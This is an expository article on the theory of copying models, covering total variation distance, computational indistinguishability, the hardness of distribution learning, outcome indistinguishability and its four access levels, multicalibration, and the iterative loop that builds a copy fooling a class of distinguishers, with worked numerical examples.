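# Outcome indistinguishability and computationally bounded standards for copying a model

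## Copying a model and telling the copy from the original

Copying a model means building a second source of outputs that can stand in for the first. The *target model* may be a language model that answers prompts, a program that estimates each patient's chance of survival, or a circuit that turns random bits into strings. The *copier* is the learning algorithm that produces the copy from the target's outputs, usually without access to the target's inner workings. Much of machine learning fits this description, since a generative model is an attempt to copy the process that produced its training text or photographs. Forgery fits it too, which is why cryptographers have contributed as much to the theory as learning theorists have.

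A copier can aim at either of two standards. The strict standard requires the copy's outputs to follow nearly the same probability distribution as the target's. The looser standard allows the two distributions to differ, even enormously, as long as no efficient test can tell an output of the copy from an output of the target. Most theorems on the hardness of copying concern the strict standard, and it is unclear how many carry over to the looser one.

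### What the copier gets and what it must deliver

The usual formal model goes back to *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994). The target is a probability distribution over strings of n bits. The copier is given a class that contains the target, such as all the distributions that circuits of a certain size can produce from random bits, but not which member of the class is the target. It receives independent outputs from the target but not the random bits used to produce them. Given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, the copier must produce a copy within distance ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time may grow only polynomially (as some fixed power) in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

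The copy can take two forms in this model. A *generator* turns random bits into fresh outputs. An *evaluator* takes a string and returns the probability that the target would produce it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains that, with unlimited time, either one can be converted into the other. For example, one can get a string's probability from a generator by running it on every possible setting of its random bits and counting how often the string appears. With limited time, the conversion can be infeasible. Kearns and colleagues studied circuits made of OR gates, each reading at most three random bits. For some of these circuits, computing the probability of a given output is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody expects to do efficiently. Yet they found an efficient algorithm that reconstructs such a circuit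 perfectly from its outputs alone. Moni Naor later built distributions where anyone can compute the probability of a string, but producing a new valid one seems to require a secret key.

Real systems differ in the same way. A generative adversarial network only generates, while a language model that writes word by word can also report how likely a given text was. A copy has to produce outputs, so it needs a generator but not necessarily an evaluator. Some hardness results therefore don't apply to copying, because they concern only evaluators. Kearns and colleagues showed, on an assumption about learning from noisy data, that no efficient algorithm can learn evaluators for the distributions of small probabilistic automata (machines that move between a few states at random and emit a bit at each move). For generators, they could prove hardness only for a much richer class, the distributions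 of all circuits of polynomial size.

Independent draws from the target are the weakest form of access a copier can have. If the target responds to inputs, the copier may have stronger access, and *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the kinds. A copier with random examples receives pairs (x, f(x)) in which the input x was picked at random, while a copier with queries picks x itself. For example, someone who finds a log of old conversations with a chatbot has examples, and someone who pays for access to the chatbot has queries. Queries are at least as useful as examples if the copier can draw inputs from the right distribution, because it can then query those inputs to produce its own examples. Whoever tests the copy may likewise have only samples or be able to make queries.

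### Distance and advantage

The strict standard needs a measure of distance. For a target with distribution P and a copy with distribution Q, the *total variation distance* is

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no output in common. Let the target be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and let the copy be a fair coin. The two differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails, so the distance is half of 0.2, which is 0.1.

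The looser standard starts from a test instead. A *distinguisher* is a procedure A that receives an output, of the target or of the copy, and answers 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is

$$\left|\Pr_{y\sim P}[A(y)=1]-\Pr_{y\sim Q}[A(y)=1]\right|.$$

A distinguisher that answers 1 on heads has advantage 0.1, because it answers 1 with probability 0.6 on the target and 0.5 on the copy. No other distinguisher does better, because one that answers 1 with probability a on heads and b on tails has advantage 0.1 × |a − b|, which is at most 0.1.

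Both numbers are 0.1 because total variation distance is the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have when its computing power is unlimited. Let A(y) be the probability that the distinguisher answers 1 on output y. Its advantage is the absolute value of the sum of A(y)(P(y) − Q(y)) over all y. The sum is largest when the distinguisher answers 1 on every output that the target produces more often than the copy does, and 0 on all the others. It then equals the total surplus of P over Q on those outputs. Since P and Q both add up to 1, this surplus equals the total deficit on the other outputs, so it is half of the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is the total variation distance.

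Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin to choose between the target and the copy, then shows one output from the chosen source. The best possible guesser names the source correctly with probability ½ + ½ × d, where d is the total variation distance. For the two coins that is 55%, compared with 50% for a blind guess. More flips would make the coins easier to tell apart, so any definition must specify how many outputs a distinguisher receives, which for now is one.

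Kearns and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the target's outputs with a code designed for the copy. If the divergence is small, the total variation distance is small too. For the coins, the divergence is about 0.029 bits, so the general inequality between the two measures gives a distance of at most 0.1003, almost exactly the true value. But a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small divergence. If a copy never produces some output that the target produces once in a billion draws, the divergence is infinite, though the total variation distance may be no more than a billionth. Proving that a target is hard to copy in total variation distance is therefore the stronger result, because it also rules out a copy with small divergence.

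### Distinguishers with limited computing power

The best distinguisher has to determine whether P(y) or Q(y) is larger for the output y it is given. That is trivial with two coins, but with the OR-gate circuits the probabilities are already intractable to compute. A similar problem arises in training generative adversarial networks, where a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell real data from generated data. Tewari writes down the ideal discriminator, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and points out that nobody can compute it efficiently, so training uses a neural network of limited size instead.

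A computational standard considers only what a distinguisher can achieve in a reasonable time. An *efficient* distinguisher runs in time polynomial in n, the length of the outputs. Two families of distributions, one pair for each n, are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient distinguisher has an advantage that shrinks faster than every inverse power of n. A version without limits and exponents is often more useful in learning theory. It fixes a class of distinguishers, such as all circuits with at most s gates, and requires that none of them has advantage above ε. The smaller the class, the weaker the requirement. A copy within total variation distance ε of its target meets the requirement for every class, but a copy that meets it for all efficient distinguishers may still be at distance close to 1.

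The idea comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, wanted an encryption scheme from which an adversary who has the encrypted text and knows the encryption method can learn nothing about the message. No public-key scheme can achieve this against an adversary with unlimited time, who can try all the keys, but against an efficient adversary it is enough that the encryptions of any two messages of equal length are computationally indistinguishable. In the same year, Andrew Yao applied the same kind of test to strings that are supposed to look random. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is a forerunner, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing set no formal bound on the interrogator's computing power.

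### Short secrets that look like randomness

Whether the two standards differ depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical output. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing the product is fast, but there is no known efficient method for recovering the primes from it on an ordinary computer. The existence of one-way functions is still a conjecture, though most of cryptography relies on it.

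One can use a one-way function to build a *pseudorandom generator*, a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient distinguisher can tell from a truly random one. With a 100-bit seed and a 200-bit output, the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost certainly not one of them. A distinguisher with unlimited time can try every seed and answer 1 if none produces the string it was given. Its advantage is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the total variation distance is also at least that large. An efficient distinguisher cannot try every seed, and if the generator is sound, no other method available to it works noticeably better than chance.

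A *pseudorandom function* does the same for a whole table of values. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to make one from a one-way function. Writing down a truly random function from 100-bit strings to 100-bit strings takes about 10³² bits. Theirs needs only a 100-bit key, and anyone who holds the key can compute any entry quickly. They proved that without the key, no efficient tester can tell the function from a truly random one, even if the tester chooses its own queries. An equivalent way to state the guarantee is as an exam. The tester queries the function wherever it likes, then names a fresh input and receives two strings in random order, one the true value and the other random. No efficient tester can pick out the true value noticeably more than half the time. This is a stronger property than looking random on random examples,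 and it means that someone trying to copy such a function gains little from being allowed to query it.

In *Learning to Impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum report Goldreich's theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if there are two efficiently samplable distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. (A counting argument shows, without any assumption, that pairs of distributions can be far apart and indistinguishable, but not that such pairs can be sampled efficiently.) They also strengthen the theorem, showing that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some efficiently samplable pair at statistical distance ε, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage close to ε. Without one-way functions, then, the computational standard would be hardly looser than the statistical one for any target and copy that run efficiently.

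### The hardness theorems and the question they leave open

The same assumption makes copying hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient copier can learn every distribution that polynomial-size circuits generate. Their hard targets output a random string together with the value of a pseudorandom function at that string, and anyone who has the function's key can run them easily. The original proof was a sketch and used Kullback–Leibler divergence; Sweke and colleagues wrote out a full proof and extended it to total variation distance. They also constructed, on a standard cryptographic assumption, a class of targets that a quantum computer can learn efficiently but no classical copier can, so whether a target can be copied efficiently may depend on the kind of machine doing the copying.

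*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) shows that an efficient algorithm for copying every small circuit to within small total variation distance could be turned into an efficient algorithm for classifying data. Whenever the data come from an efficient source, the resulting algorithm would do about as well as the best small circuit, even if no small circuit fits the labels exactly. According to *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025), Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that if one-way functions do not exist, then every class of functions is learnable on average from efficiently samplable data. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) uses digital signatures to construct targets that no efficient algorithm can copy, even though there are efficient algorithms for several closely related tasks, such as fitting labelled data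 from the same class.

All these hardness results for copying require a small statistical distance between the copy and the original. By themselves, they do not show whether copying is still hard when the copy only has to fool efficient distinguishers, because a copy may be statistically far from the original without anyone being able to detect the difference. Who could detect it depends on more than computing speed.

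A crude copier shows this without any cryptography. It stores m outputs of the target and, when asked, repeats one of them at random. Averaged over the draw of the stored list, a single output of this copy has exactly the target's distribution, so a distinguisher that sees one output and knows nothing of the list has no advantage, even with unlimited time. If the target picks uniformly among N strings, with N far larger than m, a distinguisher that has the list gains an advantage of at least 1 − m/N, which is close to 1. A distinguisher without the list gains some advantage if it sees two outputs, because the copy repeats itself with probability at least 1/m and the target with probability only 1/N. Kalavasis and colleagues exclude this sort of copying by measuring the distance with the training data held fixed, which amounts to giving the distinguisher the list.

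A copier faced with the hard, pseudorandom targets of Kearns and colleagues could output random bits instead of learning. Almost any distinguisher with the key would notice, but no efficient distinguisher without it would. Naor and Rothblum study a setting where the judge holds the secret. Alice and Bob share a secret, Eve watches what Bob sends, and Eve then has to produce a next message that Alice would take for Bob's. An efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do exist, as is usually assumed, replacing statistical distance with efficient testing does not make copying feasible in this setting, because the tester holds the secret.

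The distinguisher's access matters just as much when the copy makes predictions. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) call a predictor outcome indistinguishable if no distinguisher in a chosen class has advantage above ε in telling its simulated outcomes from real ones, given pairs of an individual and an outcome. They imagine that nature has fixed every individual's outcome in advance, 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest, and that no efficient observer can tell which half anyone belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of ½ is then wrong by ½ about every person, yet no efficient distinguisher can tell its simulated outcomes from the real ones. Their running example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival. The board may see only patients and outcomes, see the predictions too, question the program about patients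 of its own choosing, or read the code. Each step gives the board more ways to detect a difference.

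## Outcome indistinguishability and its four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues asked what it means for a program to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Each patient goes through those years only once, so there is no frequency to compare the prediction with. If the program used only the patient's age and tumour size, 70% could be the survival rate among patients who match on both. But this interpretation fails when the program uses a whole genome and a long medical history, because every patient then has a unique description. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the predictions as a way to simulate outcomes, and ask whether anyone can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

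### The definition

*Nature* is their name for the source of the real data. It is a joint distribution over individuals and outcomes. An individual i is a string of bits (say, a patient's file), and the outcome is 1 or 0 (the patient survives or dies). Let p*ᵢ be the probability that individual i has outcome 1 in reality. It may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and nothing in the definition depends on whether the world is really random. A predictor assigns each individual a number p̃ᵢ. To simulate, one picks an individual from the same distribution as before and tosses a coin that lands on 1 with probability p̃ᵢ. Let o*ᵢ be the real outcome and õᵢ the simulated one. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* (OI) for a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε if every distinguisher A in the class has

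$$\left|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes outcome indistinguishability as a comparison between the natural world and a simulated one where the predictor's numbers are, by construction, the true probabilities.

In copying, the target model plays the role of Nature, prompts are the individuals, and yes-or-no answers are the outcomes. p*ᵢ is the probability that the target answers yes to prompt i, and p̃ᵢ is the probability that the copy does. A distinguisher receives one prompt with one answer. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) sets a similar standard for language models trained on another model's responses. That standard holds only for a stated distribution of prompts, number of queries, computing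 budget and class of adversaries.

The prompts come from one shared distribution, so only the answers can give the copy away. Hasan uses this as a check on the experiment: a discriminator that receives only prompts should do no better than chance, and if it does better, something has leaked. The same fact simplifies the formula. When the answer to prompt i is yes with probability p, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability p·A(i,1) + (1 − p)·A(i,0). Subtracting the copy's version from the target's and averaging over prompts gives

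$$\text{advantage}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,(A(i,1)-A(i,0))\big]\Big|.$$

The first factor is the copy's error on the prompt, and the second is how much the distinguisher's output depends on the answer. A distinguisher has a large advantage only if the two factors are aligned across many prompts.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, turn the definition into a practical procedure. They take data that the classifier has not seen, keep every input, draw a new label for it from the classifier's own probabilities, and train a second classifier to separate the real pairs from the resampled ones. They expect this second task to usually be easier than the original one, since the inputs are identical and only the labels carry any signal. They also explain that accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. If every label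 is a fair coin toss, a classifier that always gives probability ½ and one that is always certain of the first label are both right about half the time, but only the first matches the data. A distinguisher easily detects the second because the labels drawn from it are all the same.

The strictness of the definition depends on the class of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues consider, for each set S of individuals, the distinguisher that answers 1 if the individual is in S and the outcome is 1. If the class contains this distinguisher for every possible S, only a statistically close predictor can pass. Suppose S is everyone whose probability the predictor underestimates. The distinguisher's advantage is then the average underestimate over the whole population, which must be at most ε. The same bound holds for overestimates, so the average of |p*ᵢ − p̃ᵢ|, which is the total variation distance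 between target and copy for individual-outcome pairs, is at most 2ε. But deciding who belongs to this S may require an enormous computation, so a class of efficient distinguishers may not contain the one for S.

### Passing while wrong about everyone

The formula shows why a predictor that assigns probability ½ to everyone passes in the world of hidden halves, where outcomes are fixed but look random to efficient observers. Its error is +½ on the half with p*ᵢ = 1 and −½ on the half with p*ᵢ = 0. A distinguisher's advantage is therefore a quarter of the gap between the average of A(i,1) − A(i,0) on the first half and its average on the second. If that gap were noticeable, one could efficiently guess people's halves better than chance by computing A(i,1) − A(i,0), which the example rules out. So every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. Someone with a list of the two halves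 could check whether the outcome matches the list. It always does for real outcomes and does half the time for simulated ones, so the advantage is ½, the full total variation distance.

When used as a copy, this predictor answers by coin toss where the target follows a fixed rule, so it matches the target on only half the prompts.

Dwork and colleagues offer two readings of such results. The favourable reading is that the predictor is a model of the world that no efficient analyst can refute by observation. The unfavourable one is that the learned model can be wrong without any efficient inspection revealing the error. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, adopt the favourable reading. They count learning as successful when a chosen collection of tests cannot falsify the model, and they state that this does not guarantee statistical closeness. Pseudorandomness usually means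 replacing true randomness with a simple deterministic procedure, whereas here a simple random model replaces a world that may follow complicated deterministic laws.

I see no conflict between the readings, but they matter to different people.

Outcome indistinguishability guarantees answers that look right to limited observers, but someone who wants to know how the target would respond to a particular prompt learns nothing from a copy that always outputs ½.

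Both readings also depend on what the description of an individual contains. A genome may identify a person uniquely without helping to predict whether they will repay a loan. If a new blood test revealed who was in which half, the predictor that outputs ½ would fail immediately. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding the new measurements to the description and resuming training from the old predictor. They show that this can happen only a limited number of times, because every addition that makes the predictor's outcomes noticeably easier to distinguish from real ones also allows an update that brings the predictor noticeably closer to p*.

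### Four levels of access to the copy

The distinguishers described so far receive only an individual and an outcome. Dwork and colleagues call this *no-access OI*, the lowest of four levels. At every level, their medical board receives patients' files with either real or simulated five-year outcomes. The levels differ in how much the board may learn about the program that made the predictions.

With *sample access*, each file also contains the program's prediction for that patient. Suppose every patient really has a 50% chance of survival, but the program gives each a random-looking prediction of 0 or 1. Without the predictions, real and simulated outcomes both look like coin tosses to a board with limited computing power. Sample access lets the board check whether each outcome equals its prediction. Simulated outcomes always do and real ones do half the time, so the advantage is ½. By contrast,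 a program that predicts ½ for everyone in the world of hidden halves passes at all four levels, because its predictions are all the same and its code is trivial.

*Oracle access* lets the board query the program about any patient, including invented ones. For example, the board might change one detail in a file and see how the prediction changes. These queries add power only if they depend on the file being judged. To see why, suppose the board can study the program for as long as it likes and keep t bits of notes, but loses access before the file arrives with the program's prediction for that patient. For each possible set of notes, there is a sample-access distinguisher with those notes built in, so a program that fools all 2ᵗ of them also fools the board. If the board can instead query the program after seeing the file, it can use the answers on related cases to check an outcome that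 it could not have checked by itself. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of high-stakes predictions, such as the risk scores that American courts use, should at least be able to query the program, since a record of past predictions supports only weaker checks.

*Code access* gives the board the program itself. The board can run it, which provides everything available at the lower levels, and can also analyse how it works. A longer program takes longer to run even once, so the distinguishers at this level must be allowed to grow with the program. Some predictors pass at every level, however complicated Nature is, though the top two levels may require much larger ones.

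For a copied language model that answers yes or no, the four levels correspond to seeing a prompt and an answer, seeing the copy's probability of yes as well, querying the copy on other prompts, and reading its weights. All four give access only to the copy, so the probability shown is the copy's even when the answer came from the target. Oded Goldreich, in a commentary on Dwork and colleagues, stresses that neither the predictor nor the distinguisher has access to the true probabilities. In medicine, nobody could provide them. A target model, however, is a program that somebody owns and can run, so a judge could realistically have access to it, which the four levels don't cover. The game in Hasan differs from both cases because the adversary sends prompts to a hidden model without knowing whether it is the original or the copy.

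The problem changes if the distinguisher can see the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues define *prediction indistinguishability*, in which the outcome is always real and the distinguisher sees either Nature's probability or the predictor's. If Nature is deterministic, one simple distinguisher is enough to enforce accuracy. It answers 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the probability it sees, and 1 otherwise. Nature's probabilities always match the outcome, so the distinguisher always answers 1 when it sees them. When it sees the predictor's probabilities, it answers 0 at a rate equal to the predictor's average error. Any predictor that passes with tolerance ε therefore has an average error of at most ε. A predictor that assigns ½ to everyone has an average error of ½, so it fails for any ε below ½.

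### From distinguishers to groups of inputs

The two lower levels are nearly the same as two algorithmic fairness conditions that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. The first, *multiaccuracy*, applies to a collection of groups, which may overlap. In every group S, the average prediction must be within α of the fraction of members whose outcome is 1.

A group S defines a distinguisher that outputs 1 if the individual is in S and the outcome is 1, and 0 otherwise. The distinguisher's advantage is the error in the predictor's average for the group, multiplied by the group's share of the population. A predictor that satisfies no-access OI against all these distinguishers is therefore multiaccurate, but small groups require a small tolerance ε. To keep the average within 0.05 of the true value in a group that makes up 1% of the population, ε must be at most 0.0005.

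In the other direction, each distinguisher A yields two groups, the individuals for whom A answers 1 when the outcome is 1, and those for whom it answers 1 when the outcome is 0. For example, if A answers 1 for patients over 70 who survive and for patients under 40 who die, its two groups are the over-70s and the under-40s. Suppose 30% of patients are over 70, and half of them survive, but the program predicts a 60% survival rate on average. Another 20% are under 40, and 90% of them survive, but the program predicts 85%. On real outcomes A answers 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.17, and on simulated ones with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.21. The advantage of 0.04 is the sum of the two groups' errors, 0.1 and 0.05, each weighted by the group's size. If the program had predicted 95% for the under-40s, the errors would have partly cancelled and the advantage would have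 been 0.02. In general the advantage is at most the sum of the two weighted errors, so multiaccuracy within ε/2 on all the groups guarantees no-access OI within ε. Checking whether someone is in a group takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers yield groups that are easy to recognise.

There is also a version without any loss in the tolerance. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, define multiaccuracy by functions instead of groups: the predictor's errors must be nearly uncorrelated with every function c in a class. They write the two outcomes as +1 and −1 and let p(x) be the predicted average outcome for input x. The condition is

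$$\left|\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y-p(x))]\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in the class}.$$

A distinguisher A(x,y) with values between −1 and 1 has advantage at most ε exactly when this holds for the function c(x) = (A(x,+1) − A(x,−1))/2. Here c(x) again measures how the distinguisher's output depends on the answer.

An example from Casacuberta and colleagues shows how little multiaccuracy can require. The prompts are random strings of n bits, the target's answer is the last bit, and the copy's answer is the first bit. Suppose each distinguisher's output depends only on the answer and the number of ones in the prompt. Among prompts with the same number of ones, the first bit is a one exactly as often as the last, so every such distinguisher has advantage zero. Yet the copy predicts the target's answer no better than a coin toss. It is also badly overconfident, because when it gives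 a one probability 1, the target's answer is a one only half the time.

*Calibration* rules this out. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that perfect calibration is a kind of indistinguishability, because it holds exactly when pairs of a prediction and a real outcome have the same distribution as pairs of a prediction and a simulated outcome. But calibration alone is a weak condition. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated, and a medical program can be calibrated overall while misjudging patients with a rare history.

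The second condition, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within every group S in the collection. Among members of S with prediction v, the fraction whose outcome is 1 must be within α of v. (The definition exempts values that very few members receive, which together cover at most a fraction α of S.) One can think of multicalibration as multiaccuracy on finer groups, made by splitting each S by its members' predictions. A distinguisher needs the prediction to know which finer group a patient is in, so multicalibration corresponds to sample access.

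The translation works as before, with the predictions rounded to m values. Given a group S and a value u, the distinguisher outputs 1 if the individual is in S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction rounds to u. In the other direction, a distinguisher defines one group for each outcome b and value u, made up of the individuals for whom it outputs 1 when it receives b and u. With ten values, this makes twenty groups per distinguisher. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration within ε/4 on these groups gives sample-access OI within ε. Conversely, sample-access OI within α²γ/m gives multicalibration within α on groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. With ten values and both α and γ equal to 0.1, that OI tolerance is 0.0001. The correspondence between distinguishers and groups is therefore exact, but guarantees for smaller groups require a smaller OI tolerance.

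### Tests and distinguishers

Calibration comes from the study of forecasting, where people usually speak of tests. Cryptographers often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, but Dwork and colleagues separate them. A forecaster wants to pass a test, so a higher chance of passing is better. A copy should instead make a distinguisher answer 1 as often as the target does, so answering 1 too often can be as bad as answering it too rarely.

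Their example is a distinguisher that estimates the rate of positive outcomes in two groups, S and T, and answers 0 with probability equal to the gap between the rates. If the target's rate is 50% in both groups, the distinguisher always answers 1. With a copy whose rates are 65% and 35%, it answers 1 only 70% of the time, so its advantage is 0.3. If the two are swapped, so that the target has the gap and the copy does not, the same procedure used as a test of equal treatment would give the copy the better score. It still distinguishes the copy from the target with an advantage of 0.3, because a copy that treats the groups more equally than the target does is inaccurate.

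Another limitation of forecasting tests is that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass them. The usual tests are ones that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with high probability, whatever the truth is, because otherwise failing would be weak evidence against a forecaster. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) recounts Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 proof that, for any such test, an ignorant forecaster can strategically produce forecasts that are likely to pass regardless of what happens. In effect, the forecaster only has to do as well as a fully informed one would in the worst case, whereas a copy has to match its actual target.

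This also explains why the distinguisher that enforced accuracy in prediction indistinguishability is not a test of this kind. If every true probability is ½, it answers 0 half the time even when given the true probabilities. For tests that every possible Nature is likely to pass, Dwork and colleagues prove that access to Nature's probabilities makes almost no difference, because sample-access OI and prediction indistinguishability are equivalent up to a factor of three in the tolerance. Multicalibration connects the two traditions by replacing a class of distinguishers, whose answers are neither good nor bad in themselves, with a collection of calibration tests. The true probabilities are calibrated in every group, so failing any of these tests is always evidence against the copy.

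## Learning a copy that fools a class of distinguishers

A copier can satisfy outcome indistinguishability by repeatedly finding a distinguisher that can tell the current copy from the target and correcting the copy along it, until no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε. Dwork and colleagues use this method at all four levels of access. The bound on the number of rounds depends only on ε, not on the target's complexity or the number of distinguishers. But each round requires a search through the class, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for rich classes.

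### The loop and why it stops

The copy starts by giving every prompt a probability ½ of a yes. In each round, the copier compares how often each distinguisher A outputs 1 on the target's answers and on the copy's. Let f(i) stand for A(i,1) − A(i,0), and let

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_i\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)\,f(i)\big]$$

be the signed advantage, which is positive if A outputs 1 more often on the target's answers. If Δ lies between −ε and ε for every A, the copy passes and the copier stops. Otherwise the copier picks a distinguisher that violates this, replaces each p̃ᵢ with p̃ᵢ + Δf(i), and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

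Suppose A outputs 1 when the prompt is a legal question and the answer is yes. Then f is 1 on legal questions and 0 on everything else. If the target says yes to legal questions more often than the copy does, the shift raises the copy's probability of answering yes to legal questions and leaves its other probabilities unchanged. The copier can make this shift without knowing p*. It measures how often A outputs 1 on a log of the target's answers, redraws the answers from the copy, and measures again. The difference between the two rates estimates Δ.

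To see why the loop ends, consider the copy's mean squared error, the average of (p*ᵢ − p̃ᵢ)². After a shift it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i-\Delta f(i))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*_i-\tilde p_i)^2\big]-2\Delta^2+\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(i)^2\big].$$

Since f lies between −1 and 1, the last term is at most Δ², so the shift reduces the error by at least Δ², which is more than ε². Clipping never increases the error, because the true probabilities also lie between 0 and 1. At the start, every p*ᵢ is within ½ of the copy's prediction, so the error is at most ¼. The error cannot be negative, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) shifts, which is 100 for ε = 0.05. A copier that starts from a better model needs fewer shifts. With the same ε and an initial error of 0.01, it needs at most four.

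Dwork and colleagues shift by only half as much, which lowers the guaranteed reduction to 3ε²/4 and raises the bound from 100 rounds to 133. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) analyses a version that allows for sampling error. This version shifts by εf(i)/5 whenever the estimated advantage is at least 3ε/5. The estimated rates for the target and the copy may each be off by ε/5, so the real advantage is at least ε/5 and the error falls by at least ε²/25. Working from samples therefore multiplies the bound by 25, but the number of rounds still grows as 1/ε².

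Every shift brings the copy closer to the target, but the loop can stop while the copy is still far from it. In the world of hidden halves, the loop stops before the first shift, with the error still at ¼.

### Four groups of prompts

Suppose the prompts fall into four equally common groups, and the target answers yes with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in groups 1 to 4. The class has two distinguishers. One outputs 1 when the prompt is in group 1 or 2 and the answer is yes, and the other does the same for groups 3 and 4. Neither distinguishes between the two groups in its pair. With ε = 0.05, the loop runs as follows.

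| Shift | Groups | Advantage | Copy's probabilities afterwards | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.075 | 0.725, 0.725, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.725, 0.725, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.016 |

Both advantages are now 0.0375, so the loop stops after four shifts. The general bound, with an initial error of 0.1, allows forty. With a smaller tolerance, the loop would continue, halving the remaining gap each time, and approach the copy 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2. That copy has the right average in each pair, so both distinguishers have advantage zero. But it is wrong by 0.1 in every group, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.1.

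We now add a third distinguisher, which outputs 1 when the prompt is in group 1 or 3 and the answer is yes. The copy's probabilities are 0.1 too low in both groups, which contain half of the prompts, so the advantage is 0.05. If the tolerance is below 0.05, the loop resumes and changes the copy's probabilities to 0.85, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2. The average in groups 1 and 2 is then 0.825 instead of 0.8, so the first distinguisher again has an advantage, now 0.0125. Because correcting the copy for one distinguisher can give another an advantage, the proof tracks the error rather than the number of distinguishers that the copy fools.

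As the tolerance shrinks to zero, this loop converges to the target. Fooling all three distinguishers does not guarantee this, since the copy 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0 also fools them perfectly but is at distance 0.1 from the target. The loop converges to the target because it starts at ½ and moves only along the distinguishers, and such moves can reach this particular target.

### The cost of the search

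With three distinguishers, the copier can try each in turn. Dwork and colleagues point out that for a general class, this takes time proportional to the number of distinguishers. Suppose the distinguishers are circuits with 100 gates that read a 100-bit prompt. Each gate computes one of the 16 functions of two bits and takes its inputs from at most 200 places, so there are up to (16 × 200²)¹⁰⁰, or about 2¹⁹⁰⁰, such circuits. The copier needs a way to find a good distinguisher without listing them all.

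Finding a distinguisher with a large advantage is itself a learning problem. For each logged prompt i with answer o (1 for yes, 0 for no), the copier draws a new label, which is +1 with probability (1 + o − p̃ᵢ)/2 and −1 otherwise. The average label at prompt i is then p*ᵢ − p̃ᵢ, the copy's error there. A function f's correlation with the new labels is the average of f times the label, which is the signed advantage Δ. The copier therefore needs to find a function in the class that correlates with these labels.

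As the copy improves, these labels look more and more like coin tosses. When the best remaining advantage is 0.05, a function with values +1 and −1 that achieves it agrees with the labels only 52.5% of the time. The copier therefore needs *agnostic learning*, which finds a predictor about as good as the best in the class without assuming that any function in the class fits the data well.

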